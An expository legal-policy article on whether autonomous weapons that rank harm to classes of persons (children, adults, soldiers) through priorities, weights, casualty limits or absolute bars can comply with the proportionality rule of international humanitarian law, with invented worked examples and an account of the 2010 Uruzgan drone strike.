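# Can category-based preference orderings in autonomous weapons satisfy proportionality law?

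## The proportionality rule and weapons that select their own targets

International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict or the law of war, does not forbid every civilian death. Bombing an ammunition depot can be lawful even if the attacker expects the blast to kill people who live nearby. The proportionality rule prohibits the attack, however, if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. The rule sets no numerical threshold, and commanders apply it by judging each attack individually.

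An autonomous weapon system, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Its designers could give it a preference ordering, which is a ranking of outcomes, fixed in advance, by how many people in each class are harmed. Such an ordering might put the lives of children before those of other civilians, and the lives of civilians before those of the army's own soldiers. Whether it can satisfy the proportionality rule is both a legal and a technical question, and the answer depends on the exact terms of the rule.

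### The text of the rule

States first put the proportionality rule into a treaty in 1977, in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 51(5)(b) prohibits, as one kind of indiscriminate attack, any attack that "may be expected to cause" the death or injury of civilians, damage to civilian objects, or a combination of these, where the harm "would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Article 57 repeats this wording twice. People who plan or decide on an attack must not launch one that fits this description, and an attack already under way must stop if it becomes apparent that it fits. Article 57 also requires other precautions, including choosing weapons and tactics that keep civilian harm low even where that harm would not be excessive.

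The word "proportionate" appears nowhere in these provisions. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had used it in its first draft, but some states would not accept it, so the negotiators settled on "excessive" instead (Gillard, 2018, *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*). France still voted against Article 51 because it held that the complexity of the fifth paragraph would hamper defence against an invader, though it entered no reservation to the article when it later ratified the Protocol. *Proportionality in Attack (Rule 14)* (Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck, 2005) reports this history and concludes that state practice has made the rule customary law, both in wars between states and in wars involving non-state armed groups. The rule therefore binds states such as the United States and Israel, which are not parties to the Protocol. According to Gillard, lawyers agree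 that the customary rule exists, but not that it matches the Protocol word for word. Some read it as covering every protected person, whereas the Protocol mentions only civilians.

### Harm, advantage and excess

To apply the rule, the attacker estimates the incidental harm, assesses the military advantage, and then judges whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage.

Incidental harm is the death or injury of civilians, or damage to civilian objects, that an attacker should expect from an attack on a lawful target. Gillard counts harm that would not occur but for the attack and that a reasonable person in the planner's place should have foreseen. Distance in time or space does not matter, nor does the number of causal links. If bombing a power station cuts the supply to a water purification plant and people die of waterborne disease, those deaths count if the planner could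 reasonably have foreseen each link. Deaths that the enemy inflicts in revenge for the attack do not count, because they do not arise from its physical effects. The probability of a harm affects how much it weighs, not whether it is included in the estimate. The civilians' nationality does not matter, nor does which side controls the territory they are in. The estimate therefore covers much more than the people a weapon's camera can see around the target.

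The advantage must be military, which excludes political and economic gains and any effect on civilian morale. Gisel's *The Principle of Proportionality in the Rules Governing the Conduct of Hostilities*, a report on a 2016 meeting of about twenty experts in Quebec, describes two readings of "military." The ICRC's 1987 commentary recognizes only ground gained and the destruction or weakening of enemy forces, while a wider reading includes anything that directly helps one's own operations or hinders the enemy's. The advantage must also be "concrete and direct," meaning substantial and fairly close at hand. Under the British military manual, a "pious hope" of improvement in the long term does not qualify. The advantage also depends on the chance of success, so attacking a valuable target offers less advantage if the attack will probably miss.

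The military advantage of striking a target also depends on the rest of the operation. When they ratified the Protocol, ten states declared that they would assess military advantage from the attack as a whole and not from isolated parts. The usual illustration comes from 1944, when the Allies bombed bridges, airfields and fuel dumps in the Pas de Calais, mainly to make the Germans expect the landing there and not in Normandy. The raids gained the Allies a great deal as part of this deception, though destroying each bridge gained little by itself. A sensor therefore cannot determine a target's military value by observing the target alone.

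The Protocol supplies no method for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Gillard accepts this but argues that the comparison is still possible, since lawyers weigh unlike things in other fields, such as individual rights against national security, and commanders do it constantly. Some cases are easy. A Belgian manual treats the bombing of an isolated fuel tanker in the middle of a densely populated city as excessive, and a Canadian one treats an air strike on an ammunition depot beside a farmer ploughing a field as acceptable. Gillard cautions that even the tanker example rests on the unstated assumptions that the tanker is worth fairly little and that the harm would be fairly great. If either assumption is wrong, the answer may change. In less clear cases, attackers who have gathered the information they should, and who act reasonably and in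 good faith, have what the ICRC's commentary calls "a fairly broad margin of judgment". Even with this margin, an attack can be unlawful without the harm vastly outweighing the advantage, and Gillard finds no indication that the imbalance needs to be significant.

"Expected" and "anticipated" place the judgment before the attack, so the result does not settle whether the attack was lawful. A bombing that kills thirty people in a cellar no reasonable planner could have known about may still have been lawful, while a reckless strike on a crowded street is unlawful even if it happens to kill nobody. Lawfulness depends on the information reasonably available from all sources at the time, together with anything more the attacker knew. A staff that plans a raid over several days can reasonably obtain far more information than troops who must respond within minutes.

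Under the reasonable commander test, a proportionality assessment is judged by what a reasonably well-informed commander would have concluded from the information available. The test comes from international criminal law, so one expert at the Quebec meeting wanted to remove the words "military commander" from the IHL standard. Several others wanted to keep them because the decision falls to a person with military training and experience. Gisel also records disagreement over whether the standard is objective or subjective, and some regret that states and armed forces have published so little about what "excessive" means. Anyone who hopes to program the standard therefore has no agreed statement of it to work from.

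### Distinction and the classes of persons

Proportionality applies only when the target is lawful. The principle of distinction, in Article 48 of the Protocol, requires the parties to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct their operations only against military objectives. A commander who aims at civilians breaks the law however great the advantage. A ranking that made civilians merely the least preferred targets would therefore be unlawful whether or not the expected harm was excessive. It remains an open question how a ranking might deal with people who are near a lawful target but are not themselves the target.

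The Protocol sorts people by status and by conduct. Combatants are members of a party's armed forces, apart from medical personnel and chaplains, and they have the right to take part in the fighting. A civilian is essentially anyone who does not belong to the armed forces, and in case of doubt the attacker must treat a person as a civilian. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and during that time their deaths do not count as incidental harm. The line is harder to draw when one side is an armed group rather than a state. Some lawyers regard the group's members as civilians who lose protection only while they fight. Others hold that some or all of them are lawful targets for as long as they belong to the group.

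The law forbids targeting a fighter who is hors de combat, or out of the fight. Article 41 covers people who are in the enemy's power, who clearly express an intention to surrender, or who are unconscious or otherwise unable to defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape. A wounded soldier is still not a civilian, and lawyers disagree about whether his incidental death counts in the proportionality assessment.

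Appearance is a poor guide to any of these categories. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper first published in October 2025, describes a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. He keeps his protection if he steals them for personal gain, but if he does it to help the enemy, he is taking a direct part in hostilities and loses his protection for as long as that lasts. A soldier laying down a rifle to surrender and one about to shoulder it may produce much the same sensor readings, and a person's status can change within seconds. Age appears in none of the definitions, so an ordering with a separate class for children adds a distinction that they do not contain.

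### Weapons that strike on a target profile

Bruun, Bo and Goussac (2023) noted in *Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* that autonomous weapons had no internationally agreed definition, although states had been discussing them for almost ten years, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their own working definition, written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, is very close to the ICRC's. In both, a person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure heat, light, movement, shape, weight or sound in the surroundings. The weapon strikes when the readings match a target profile, a general description such as the infrared signature of a type of military vehicle. The person who activates the weapon has chosen a kind of target but not a particular one, and often will not know exactly what it will hit, or where or when.

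Only the ability to select its own targets makes a weapon autonomous in the relevant sense. An aircraft that navigates by itself does not qualify if a person picks the target, nor does a missile that locks on to a target somebody has already chosen, nor does software that advises a commander. The weapon does not have to use artificial intelligence. A landmine counts as a crude autonomous weapon because pressure or proximity sets it off and its user does not choose the victim.

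Armed forces now use weapons that select their own targets mainly against objects. Close-in weapon systems shoot down incoming missiles, active protection systems on vehicles stop projectiles at short range, and other autonomous weapons attack radars and warships. According to the ICRC, most of them operate only where civilians are absent or kept out by barriers. Many stay fixed in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Under these conditions the proportionality judgment is seldom hard, because there is hardly any civilian harm to weigh. Mines are the major exception, and the harm they did led a large majority of states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

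The conditions under which autonomous weapons are used are becoming less restrictive. The ICRC points to swarms, AI in targeting, and offensive weapons such as loitering munitions, which can wait over an area until a target appears. It also sees a widening range of targets and settings. As that range widens, a weapon that targets only vehicles will sometimes encounter one with people standing beside it. The ICRC proposes a treaty that would confine autonomous weapons to places without civilians and forbid their use against people. A preference ordering would instead let the weapon operate among people and fix beforehand how it treats them.

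### A case with nobody to ask

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition over a stretch of road to destroy enemy troop carriers, and the enemy then jams its radio link. An hour later, with four minutes of fuel left, the munition detects a troop carrier stopped beside a village well. The software classifies the figures around it as three children, two unarmed adults and a soldier lying on the ground. The carrier is facing some of the commander's own infantry, who are resting two kilometres further on. The carrier is a military objective, so the principle of distinction permits an attack on it.

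The munition holds off under an ordering that puts children above everyone else, but it may well strike under one that puts the army's own soldiers first. Both decisions depend on who would die and how many. But the proportionality rule requires comparing the civilian deaths with what the army would gain by destroying this carrier now. The carrier might hold the troops who are about to overrun the infantry, or it might be standing at the well because its engine has failed. Its outline is the same in both cases. A ranking of persons would have to substitute for the comparison the rule requires, either alone or with limits the commander set before launch.

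## Four ways to write priorities over persons into a weapon

A programmer who wants a weapon to protect children ahead of other civilians can use strict priority, fixed weights, casualty limits or absolute bars, and the weapon may act differently under each. In all four, the software sorts the people near the target into classes and estimates how many in each class a strike would kill. Let d₁ be the expected deaths in the highest class, d₂ those in the next class, and so on. In the simplest version, the highest class is children and the next is adult civilians.

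Under strict priority, the software first compares two outcomes by the expected deaths in the highest class. The outcome with fewer ranks higher, however many deaths are expected in lower classes. If the numbers are equal, the software compares the next class down. Philosophers also call this lexical priority, because dictionaries order words in the same way.

Fixed weights allow the classes to be traded against each other. Each class gets a number w, and the software computes

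H = w₁ × d₁ + w₂ × d₂ + …

The outcome with the lower H ranks higher. If every weight is 1, H is the expected number of deaths. If a child has a weight of 2 and an adult a weight of 1, one child counts as much as two adults, and three adults outweigh a child. The programmer could add terms for injuries and damaged houses, which the proportionality rule also covers.

A casualty limit permits a strike if H ≤ T, where T depends on the class of target. A missile launcher would have a higher T than a supply truck. Armed forces already use such figures, partly to decide how senior an officer must approve a strike. An absolute bar forbids any strike expected to harm even one member of a named class, so no harms need to be added up.

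Only strict priority and fixed weights are true preference orderings, because they rank any two outcomes against each other. However, they do not settle whether to strike. Holding fire is always an option and kills none of the people around the target, so an ordering of civilian deaths ranks it above every strike that would kill a civilian. A weapon that simply chose the top-ranked option would never carry out such a strike. A casualty limit turns the ordering into a decision by setting a maximum H for a strike. An absolute bar forbids some strikes without ranking the rest.

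In *Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices*, Kwik, Zurek and van Engers outline a targeting system that keeps legal testing separate from ranking. The software first discards every option that fails a legal test, then ranks the rest by military advantage.

### One launcher and four civilians

Suppose an autonomous weapon finds an enemy missile launcher with a child standing to the west of it and three adults to the east. A strike from overhead would kill all four. With a smaller charge, the weapon could attack from the west and kill only the child, or from the east and kill only the adults. All three attacks would destroy the launcher. Let a child have a weight of 2 and an adult a weight of 1, let T be 4 for launchers, and let the absolute bar apply to children. These numbers are invented, and whether the law allows a child to count for more than an adult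 is a separate question.

| Option | Deaths | Strict priority | Fixed weights | Casualty limit | Absolute bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | None | Ranks 1st | H = 0, ranks 1st | No strike | No strike |
| From the east | 3 adults | Ranks 2nd | H = 3, ranks 3rd | Permitted | Permitted |
| From the west | 1 child | Ranks 3rd | H = 2, ranks 2nd | Permitted | Forbidden |
| From overhead | 1 child, 3 adults | Ranks 4th | H = 5, ranks 4th | Forbidden | Forbidden |

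If the weapon attacks, strict priority sends it in from the east and fixed weights send it in from the west. The casualty limit permits both approaches. It forbids the overhead strike only because the child counts for more than the others. If everyone counted equally, H would be 4 and the limit would permit that strike too.

If there are forty adults on the east side instead of three, strict priority still favours the eastern approach, because no number of adults outweighs one child. Fixed weights favour the western approach, which has an H of 2, against 40 for the eastern. The casualty limit permits only the western approach. The absolute bar forbids the western approach but permits the eastern one, which kills forty people, because it doesn't restrict harm to adults. A bar that names a single class therefore needs a casualty limit as well, and with both in force the weapon holds fire in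 this case.

### People who may not be there

The table treats it as certain who will die. In practice, the software has only probabilities, and expected deaths are an average weighted by them. Kwik and colleagues describe a calculation in which the software predicts the possible results of each option, scores each result, and weights each score by the result's probability.

Suppose the child is walking away from the launcher, and the weapon can attack only from overhead. If q is the probability that the child is still within the blast, then H = 3 + 2q. The limit of 4 permits the strike if q is no more than one half. This fits the proportionality rule fairly well, since the likelihood of a harm affects how much it weighs. But because H is an average, it does not show how bad the worst case is. A one per cent chance of killing 300 people sheltering in a basement adds 3 to H, as much as the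 certain deaths of three adults.

*Out of the Loop* (2013), an article on autonomous weapons in the *Harvard National Security Journal*, applies the presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt to the estimate of incidental harm as well as to the choice of target. The presumption holds only when the doubt is serious enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate. If a person beside the launcher has a 40 per cent chance of being a civilian, averaging adds 0.4 of a death to H. Where the presumption applies, that person counts as a whole civilian, so software that only averages will underestimate the harm.

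The presumption covers civilian status but not age. *Out of the Loop* suggests that a sensor could recognize a possible child by size, and treats this as evidence that the person is not a combatant. In a weapon with a separate class for children, the same size reading would also change the weight assigned to the person, so mistaking a short adult for a child could raise H.

Small probabilities cause more trouble for strict priority. Suppose an attack from the west has a one in a thousand chance of killing a child and carries no other risk, while an attack from the east is certain to kill forty adults and no children. Strict priority favours the eastern attack, because 0.001 expected child deaths is more than zero. Fixed weights would give the same answer only if a child counted for more than 40,000 adults. The smaller the risk to the child, the larger the weight would have to be, so no finite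 weight can reproduce strict priority once the calculation includes fractions of a death.

Huemer (2010) argues in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* that ethical theories that give some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding, or paradoxical. An absolute bar on harming children faces the same problem, because the programmer has to define "expected to harm". If any chance of harm is enough, the weapon can hardly ever fire in inhabited areas, and if only certainty is enough, the bar will hardly ever apply. A cut-off of, say, 10 per cent may be workable in practice, but the bar would then no longer be absolute. It would also allow two separate strikes that each carry a 9 per cent risk of harming a child, but forbid a single strike with their combined risk of about 17 per cent.

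### The same deaths and a different advantage

Better sensors could remove much of this uncertainty, but the main difficulty with ranking persons would remain even if the weapon identified everyone present correctly.

The overhead strike, which kills one child and three adults, could happen in two different battles. In the first, the launcher is the last air-defence launcher guarding its part of the front, and destroying it would let the attacker's aircraft through. In the second, it is one of fifty, and the other forty-nine would cover the gap. This example assumes that the four deaths are lawful in the first battle and excessive in the second. A function that takes only the classes and numbers of persons has the same input in both battles, so it must give the same answer. The weapon will therefore either make an unlawful attack in the second battle or pass up a lawful one in the first.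 Changing the weights, adding classes of persons or using a neural network trained on the same inputs makes no difference.

This assumes that the same deaths can be lawful in one battle and excessive in another. *Out of the Loop* supports the assumption on the grounds that the law tolerates more incidental harm when an attacker can reasonably anticipate a greater advantage. The article compares two attacks on the same command facility, each expected to kill five civilians. One takes place early in a war, and the other when the enemy is in disarray and close to defeat. The earlier attack offers a greater military advantage. The ICRC likewise accepts that the advantage from destroying "identical objects" changes with the wider military situation.

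For some pairs of cases, the commander's margin of judgment is probably broad enough to cover both verdicts in both battles, as a sceptic could object. But one pair where it is not is enough for the argument, and such a pair is easy to construct. If the launcher that is one of fifty is replaced with a burnt-out wreck that has no military use, an attack on it that kills four civilians gains nothing and breaks the rule on any reading.

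The ranking could also take some account of advantage by counting the attacker's own soldiers, whom the launcher might kill if it survived. It would then weigh deaths from holding fire as well as deaths from striking, and could favour a strike. Whether those soldiers belong in the balance is disputed, and counting them would capture only part of the advantage. The software would also have to predict how many soldiers this launcher would kill, which would require the same picture of the battle that a commander uses to judge advantage.

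The argument shows that no ranking of persons can reproduce the rule, but a weapon can still obey it, because the rule forbids excessive attacks and never requires an attack. An absolute bar on any strike that might harm a civilian would prevent disproportionate attacks, provided that the weapon's estimate of harm is complete. The ICRC's proposal to use autonomous weapons only where civilians are absent has much the same effect, although it restricts where the weapons are used rather than what their software may choose. The military drawback of an absolute bar is that the weapon would have to spare the last launcher on the front if a single civilian stood beside it.

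### Adding the class of target

The obvious repair is to tell the software what it is attacking. Kwik and colleagues write the proportionality rule as a fraction: an attack is lawful if incidental harm divided by military advantage is no more than a threshold p. Multiplying both sides by the advantage turns this into a casualty limit:

incidental harm ≤ p × military advantage

T is therefore a number that expresses a judgment somebody has already made about advantage. If the last launcher is worth 12 on some scale, one launcher among fifty is worth 2, and p is one half, the limits are 6 and 1. The overhead strike, with an H of 5, is within the limit for the last launcher but exceeds the limit for one among fifty. It is disputed whether anybody can measure advantage on such a scale, but the formula shows why a casualty limit can come closer to the rule than an ordering of persons can.

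*Out of the Loop* suggests programming a weapon with a maximum level of civilian harm for attacking a tank, after a person has decided that this level generally satisfies the proportionality rule. Because military advantage depends on context, the article says the level must be either very conservative or adjustable. One civilian death per tank would generally be reasonable in high-intensity fighting. If the fighting were so light that destroying a tank did not justify even one civilian death, the commander would not use a weapon with a fixed limit.

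The philosopher Zając (2023), who examines proportionality as an ethical principle but starts from its legal wording, calls such figures "price tags". Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian deaths they would accept to destroy a typical tank in a particular sector.

The class of target lets the software treat a launcher differently from a truck, but not one launcher differently from another. The last launcher on the front and one of fifty belong to the same class and have the same T, so the earlier argument applies again. In Zając's own example, a single tank may matter little until it blocks the road that the attacker has picked as the main route of an offensive. The tank's value depends on the attacker's plan, since the same tank in the same place would still matter little if the commander had picked a different road.

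More inputs would narrow the gap. *Out of the Loop* proposes raising the limit when the weapon finds a concentration of tanks or a tank heading towards the front. Zając quotes a proposal to consider how many other targets the attacker has already destroyed, which would help to distinguish the last launcher from one of fifty. But two targets can match on every input and still differ in value. Software with enough inputs to rule this out would be assessing military advantage in full, and the ranking of persons would be a small part of the calculation.

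Zając's best reply is that a limit does not need to follow every change in advantage. Destroying a working tank nearly always weakens the enemy to some extent, so commanders can base the limit on that minimum and ignore any further gain. In the formula, T becomes p times the lowest advantage in the class, which gives a limit of 1 for the launchers. The weapon would then withhold the unlawful strike, but also the lawful overhead strike on the last launcher. Nearly all errors about advantage would consist of withholding lawful strikes.

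This also helps Zając answer an objection from Marcus Wagner, who wrote in 2014 that nobody can determine in advance the value of destroying a radar installation at a particular moment. Zając agrees that an exact figure is impossible, but he thinks reasonable people would accept that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in the overwhelming majority of scenarios, and that killing one is acceptable in most. A conservative limit requires only that much precision, though it also requires a minimum advantage that holds across the class.

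Some targets have no such minimum. Zając mentions enemy forces about to surrender and vehicles that have broken down or been abandoned, which a weapon would probably fail to recognize as such. If the class includes such vehicles, the lowest advantage in it is close to zero. T then falls to about zero too, and the casualty limit becomes an absolute bar on harming civilians.

Zając does not think commanders have to go that far. Soldiers also fire at abandoned vehicles by mistake, and destroying one at least stops the enemy from recovering it. He asks commanders to consider how often the weapon is likely to make this error. This in effect replaces the lowest advantage in the class with an average. If one launcher in five is a worthless wreck and the others are worth 2, the average is 1.6 and the limit drops from 1 to 0.8 instead of to zero.

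The ICRC's position leaves little room for such averaging, because every strike the weapon might make must be proportionate. The user may assess several strikes together only when they belong to one combined attack, such as a raid on the radars of a single air-defence system. The proportionality rule's wording gives Zając some support, because it refers to the advantage anticipated, and a commander who cannot tell working launchers from wrecks can reasonably anticipate an advantage somewhere between the two. That defence is much weaker if a drone operator could have told them apart, since an attacker must do everything feasible to verify the target.

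## Whether one civilian may count for more than another

A weapon that gives a child a weight of 2 and an adult a weight of 1 treats the child's death as worse than the adult's. Most lawyers find no basis for this in the proportionality rule. Article 51(5)(b) refers to civilians without dividing them into classes, and nothing in the negotiating record suggests that the drafters considered doing so. *Collateral kids* (Provost and Wijenayake, 2024) challenges this reading but accepts that it is the usual one. It quotes a 2021 book by Amichai Cohen and David Zlotogorski, who write that the formal rule gives equal value to the lives of young men, old men, women and children.

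The experts who met in Quebec in 2016 mostly agreed that one civilian should not count for more than another. According to Gisel, several of them held that "a life is a life", whatever the civilian's age or side. The one dissenter suggested that medical personnel might count for more because they save other civilians. The group generally rejected giving more weight to a spiritual leader than to other people, or to a kindergarten than to a prison. The experts thought such distinctions too fine for armed forces to draw during hostilities. They also feared that giving some lives more weight would lead to giving less to others, such as those of lower castes, ethnic minorities, women and collaborators.

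This fear has some basis, because weights of 2 for a child and 1 for an adult rank every pair of outcomes exactly as weights of 1 and ½ do. One can't tell from the ordering alone whether its author gave children more weight or adults less.

In practice, however, commanders do take age into account. Several of the Quebec experts described an "instinctive bias" towards caution when children might die, which they attributed to ethics rather than law. Lawyers have little guidance for turning that bias into instructions. Daniel Reisner, a former head of international law in the Israeli armed forces, complained in an interview that proportionality supplies no exchange rate, and asked whether one dead child equals one dead adult or five.

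### The argument for weighing children more

Provost and Wijenayake argue that if an attacker knows, or could reasonably know, that some of the expected victims are children, the law already requires the attacker to give more weight to the harm to those children in deciding whether the attack is excessive. Many commanders are inclined to do this.

Those who would give children more weight start from the treaties. Article 77 of Additional Protocol I makes children "the object of special respect", and the Fourth Geneva Convention provides for admitting those under 15 to safety zones and for removing children from besieged areas. Yoram Dinstein, in a 2022 treatise, thinks this special protection would mean little in practice if attackers ignored it when judging whether civilian harm is excessive. He refuses to equate twenty adults in a pub with twenty toddlers in a kindergarten, though Provost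 and Wijenayake note that he gives no analysis or source. The same provisions can support the opposite conclusion, because the drafters wrote special rules for children on evacuation, care and recruitment and could have written one into the proportionality rule, but did not.

Article 57 also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that their objectives are not "subject to special protection". Provost and Wijenayake read this as a duty to find out whether children are in the strike zone. Kudrin (2026), in *Counting Children in War*, calls this interpretation controversial. It fits the wording awkwardly, because the clause concerns what the attacker is aiming at, such as a building that turns out to be a hospital, rather than children near a lawful target.

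Provost and Wijenayake sought evidence of military practice by interviewing ten current or former members of the Canadian, Dutch, Indian, Israeli and Sri Lankan forces. None seemed indifferent to children among the expected victims. A retired Israeli military lawyer described a basic rule that targeted killings must not kill children, which amounts to an absolute bar, although Provost and Wijenayake add that the war that began in October 2023 has changed what Israel accepts. An Indian colonel said that nobody can look out for children while bullets are flying. Ten interviews cannot show how armed forces in general behave, and officers from the United States, Britain, France and Australia were reluctant to discuss the subject.

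Customary law arises only where states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The main gap is evidence of that belief, and more interviews would not close it, because officers may spare children out of pity or to keep local support. Kudrin, who wants the law to give children more weight, concedes that no such rule has formed, mainly because too few states have declared themselves legally bound. Some of Kudrin's evidence is also thin. An American instruction on collateral damage estimation gives the example of a high-risk target where the pattern of life indicates two women and three children. Kudrin infers that women and children count for more, but the example would fit equally well if any five civilians made a strike high-risk.

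Provost and Wijenayake also draw an analogy with property. Lawyers accept that a monument such as the Old Bridge at Mostar weighs more than an ordinary bridge, so they don't treat all civilian harm alike. The experts in Quebec likewise valued a school above a shop and a house above a garage, but they did so based on how useful each is to civilians. On that view, the analogy gives little support for valuing some civilians above others, because ranking a school above a shop measures only how much people lose.

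Blast tends to injure children more severely than adults. If the same explosion is more likely to kill a child, a competent estimate of expected deaths already reflects this, and giving a child's death extra weight for the same reason counts the vulnerability twice. Kudrin makes a related point that attackers could count lasting psychological trauma as incidental harm if they can foresee it. Both adjustments raise the estimated harm to children without making any one death worth more than another. The remaining argument for giving a child's death a weight above 1 is largely moral, and rests on people seeing children as innocent and dependent.

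### Six children at a birthday party

Provost and Wijenayake open with a case in which intelligence officers have traced the leader of an armed group to an isolated house, and a drone's infrared camera shows eight people inside. Nobody knows who the other seven are, so the law presumes that they are civilians, although some are probably bodyguards. The commander then learns that six of the seven are children under ten, gathered for a birthday party.

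Assume a strike would kill everyone in the house. If an adult has a weight of 1 and a child a weight of w, then H = 6w + 1, where the 1 stands for the person still unidentified. H was 7 before the news about the children. Provost and Wijenayake propose no figure for w, so the weights and casualty limits below are invented.

| Weight of a child | H | Limit of 5 | Limit of 10 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
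| 1 | 7 | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted |
| 2 | 13 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 3 | 19 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Permitted |
| 5 | 31 | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Absolute bar | Not needed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The weight changes the answer only if the limit is at least 7 but less than 6w + 1. If the leader is a minor figure whose death would justify at most five civilian deaths, the strike is unlawful whoever is in the house. If his importance raises the limit to 20, doubling or tripling the children's weight makes no difference. Provost and Wijenayake accept that the weight alone does not decide the case. They put children and adults on one scale but do not compare that scale with military advantage. They leave the verdict to facts such as the leader's strategic importance and the chance of capturing him or attacking him elsewhere.

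Their argument doesn't establish which row of the table to use either. "Special respect" could equally mean a weight of 1.1, which would rarely stop a strike, or a weight of 5, which would often stop one. Software with fixed weights needs a specific number, whereas a commander can leave the weight vague.

Kudrin describes three forms that a rule on children could take. It could impose extra duties to verify the target and call off the attack, give harm to children more weight in the commander's judgment, or lower the permitted harm by a set amount when children are present. A fixed weight puts the third, numerical form into practice, and Kudrin calls that form "doctrinally bold and operationally risky". The extra duties might suit a machine better. A weapon that detected a child could hold fire until a person had looked again, but if it had lost its radio link, no one could take that second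 look and it could only keep holding fire.

Giving children a high weight also rewards an enemy who hides behind them, a risk Kudrin lists. Under a limit of 10, the enemy needs eleven children to block a strike if each has a weight of 1, but only three if each has a weight of 5.

### Whether extra protection lowers anybody else

One objection to giving children more weight is that it discriminates against other civilians, above all men. Provost and Wijenayake cite Hedi Viterbo, whose 2021 essay "Palestinian Men's Lives Matter" criticized the singling out of children and women. They answer that the Geneva Conventions forbid only adverse distinction, which means treating people worse on grounds such as sex, race, nationality, religion or political opinion. Article 12 of the First Convention bans adverse distinction by sex in the care of the wounded but also requires consideration for women's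 specific needs, so favourable treatment can be lawful. On this view, extra weight for children takes nothing away from adults and only increases the number of attacks a commander must reconsider.

If a weapon merely decides whether to strike, and adults keep their full weight, counting children for more can rule out strikes but cannot permit new ones. Suppose the limit on weighted civilian deaths is 10. If a child counts as 2 and an adult as 1, a strike may kill up to ten adults, as it could when everyone counted as 1, but only five children. If a child counts as 1 and an adult as ½, the weapon ranks all outcomes in the same order but may kill up to twenty adults. An army could get much the same result less visibly by counting children as 2 and adults as 1, then raising the limit to keep the strikes it would otherwise lose. Anyone reviewing such a weapon therefore has to check the weights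 and the limit together.

The reply is weaker when the weapon chooses between attacks. In the launcher example, one child is to the west and three adults are to the east. If a child has a weight of 2, the weapon attacks from the west and the child dies. If a child has a weight of 4, it attacks from the east and kills three adults who would otherwise have lived. For those adults, giving the child extra protection has the same effect as ranking them lower. If every civilian life weighs the same, the eastern attack may also breach the duty to minimize civilian deaths. Provost and Wijenayake want attackers to choose the weapon that does less harm to children when the military advantage is equal, but they don't settle how many adults may die as a result.

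The law gives even less support to weights based on nationality or allegiance. Incidental harm includes civilians of every nationality, and no nationality has a special need for protection from blast. A bonus for the attacker's own nationals would simply be a discount on everyone else. Civilians who sympathize with the enemy keep their full protection until they take a direct part in hostilities, so giving them a lower weight would penalize them for their opinions. (Whether an army may favour its own soldiers is a separate dispute.)

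Sex is a harder case, because the Conventions allow some favourable treatment of women, and Dinstein mentions women alongside children. But a provision about women's medical needs doesn't show that a woman's death is worse than a man's. Provost and Wijenayake themselves regard the idea that women lack agency as patriarchal. Extra weight for women and children would leave adult men at the bottom of the civilian scale, which Viterbo objects to. Designers who set the weights by hand can leave out sex and nationality, but weights learned from data may reflect them without anyone having chosen this.

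### What counts as a child

A state that weighted children differently from adults would have to define a child. IHL traditionally protects children under 15, and the International Criminal Court applies that age to the crime of recruiting child soldiers. The 1989 Convention on the Rights of the Child generally sets the age at 18, as do several provisions of the Geneva Conventions and their Protocols, and the ICRC's study of customary law mainly follows them. A camera cannot verify whether someone is under 15 or under 18. An Israeli military lawyer told Provost and Wijenayake that the question in practice is "does that look like a child?" By that test, a 16-year-old would pass for an adult.

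American forces have also sorted people by apparent age, using the label "military-age male". The United States maintains that the label has no legal effect, and since 2023 its Law of War Manual has stated that being a military-age male is not enough to make someone a target. But the *New York Times* reported in 2012 that the Obama administration counted every military-age male in a strike zone as a combatant. A source with experience of targeting in Afghanistan described a similar practice there, saying that men killed in a strike were recorded as enemies unless evidence showed otherwise. This reverses the legal presumption that a person is a civilian in case of doubt.

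The label has no official minimum age. Some users take 16 as a baseline, while one person interviewed by the researcher Sarah Shoker put it at around 12 in Afghanistan. Provost and Wijenayake cite the practice as a sign that armed forces can assess age on the battlefield. The practice shows that they try, but the record of one strike in 2010 gives reason to doubt how well they do it.

### The Uruzgan strike

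On 21 February 2010, American and Afghan troops were searching a village in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, when an aircraft spotted vehicles a few miles away. A Predator drone followed the vehicles for more than three hours. The group grew to three vehicles carrying about thirty people. The drone's crew sat in Nevada, and image analysts called screeners watched the same video in Florida. The transcripts are in the file of the military investigation. Holder (2021) analyses them in *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, and the geographer Derek Gregory uses them for a minute-by-minute account in *Under Afghan Skies (3)*.

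Shortly after 5:30 a.m., the screeners reported at least one child beside a vehicle, and then two. The drone's sensor operator doubted that anyone would have children out at that hour, and its pilot asked why the screeners were so quick to report children but not a rifle. The pilot then reported "possible children" to the air controller on the ground with the troops.

Two hours later the controller asked whether they were talking about teenagers or toddlers. The sensor operator suggested an age of about twelve, the pilot reported "potential adolescents", and a screener agreed. The controller answered that a twelve- or thirteen-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous. The exchange took about two minutes, and Holder points out that only the words used to describe the scene had changed. The drone team did not mention children when it passed the attack order to two helicopters.

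Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. According to *Under Afghan Skies (1)*, also by Gregory, they included students, shopkeepers and people on their way to medical appointments. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 dead and 12 injured, and the injured included children aged 5, 12 and 14. According to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, the investigators concluded that the drone crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs of civilians. They still found no breach of IHL.

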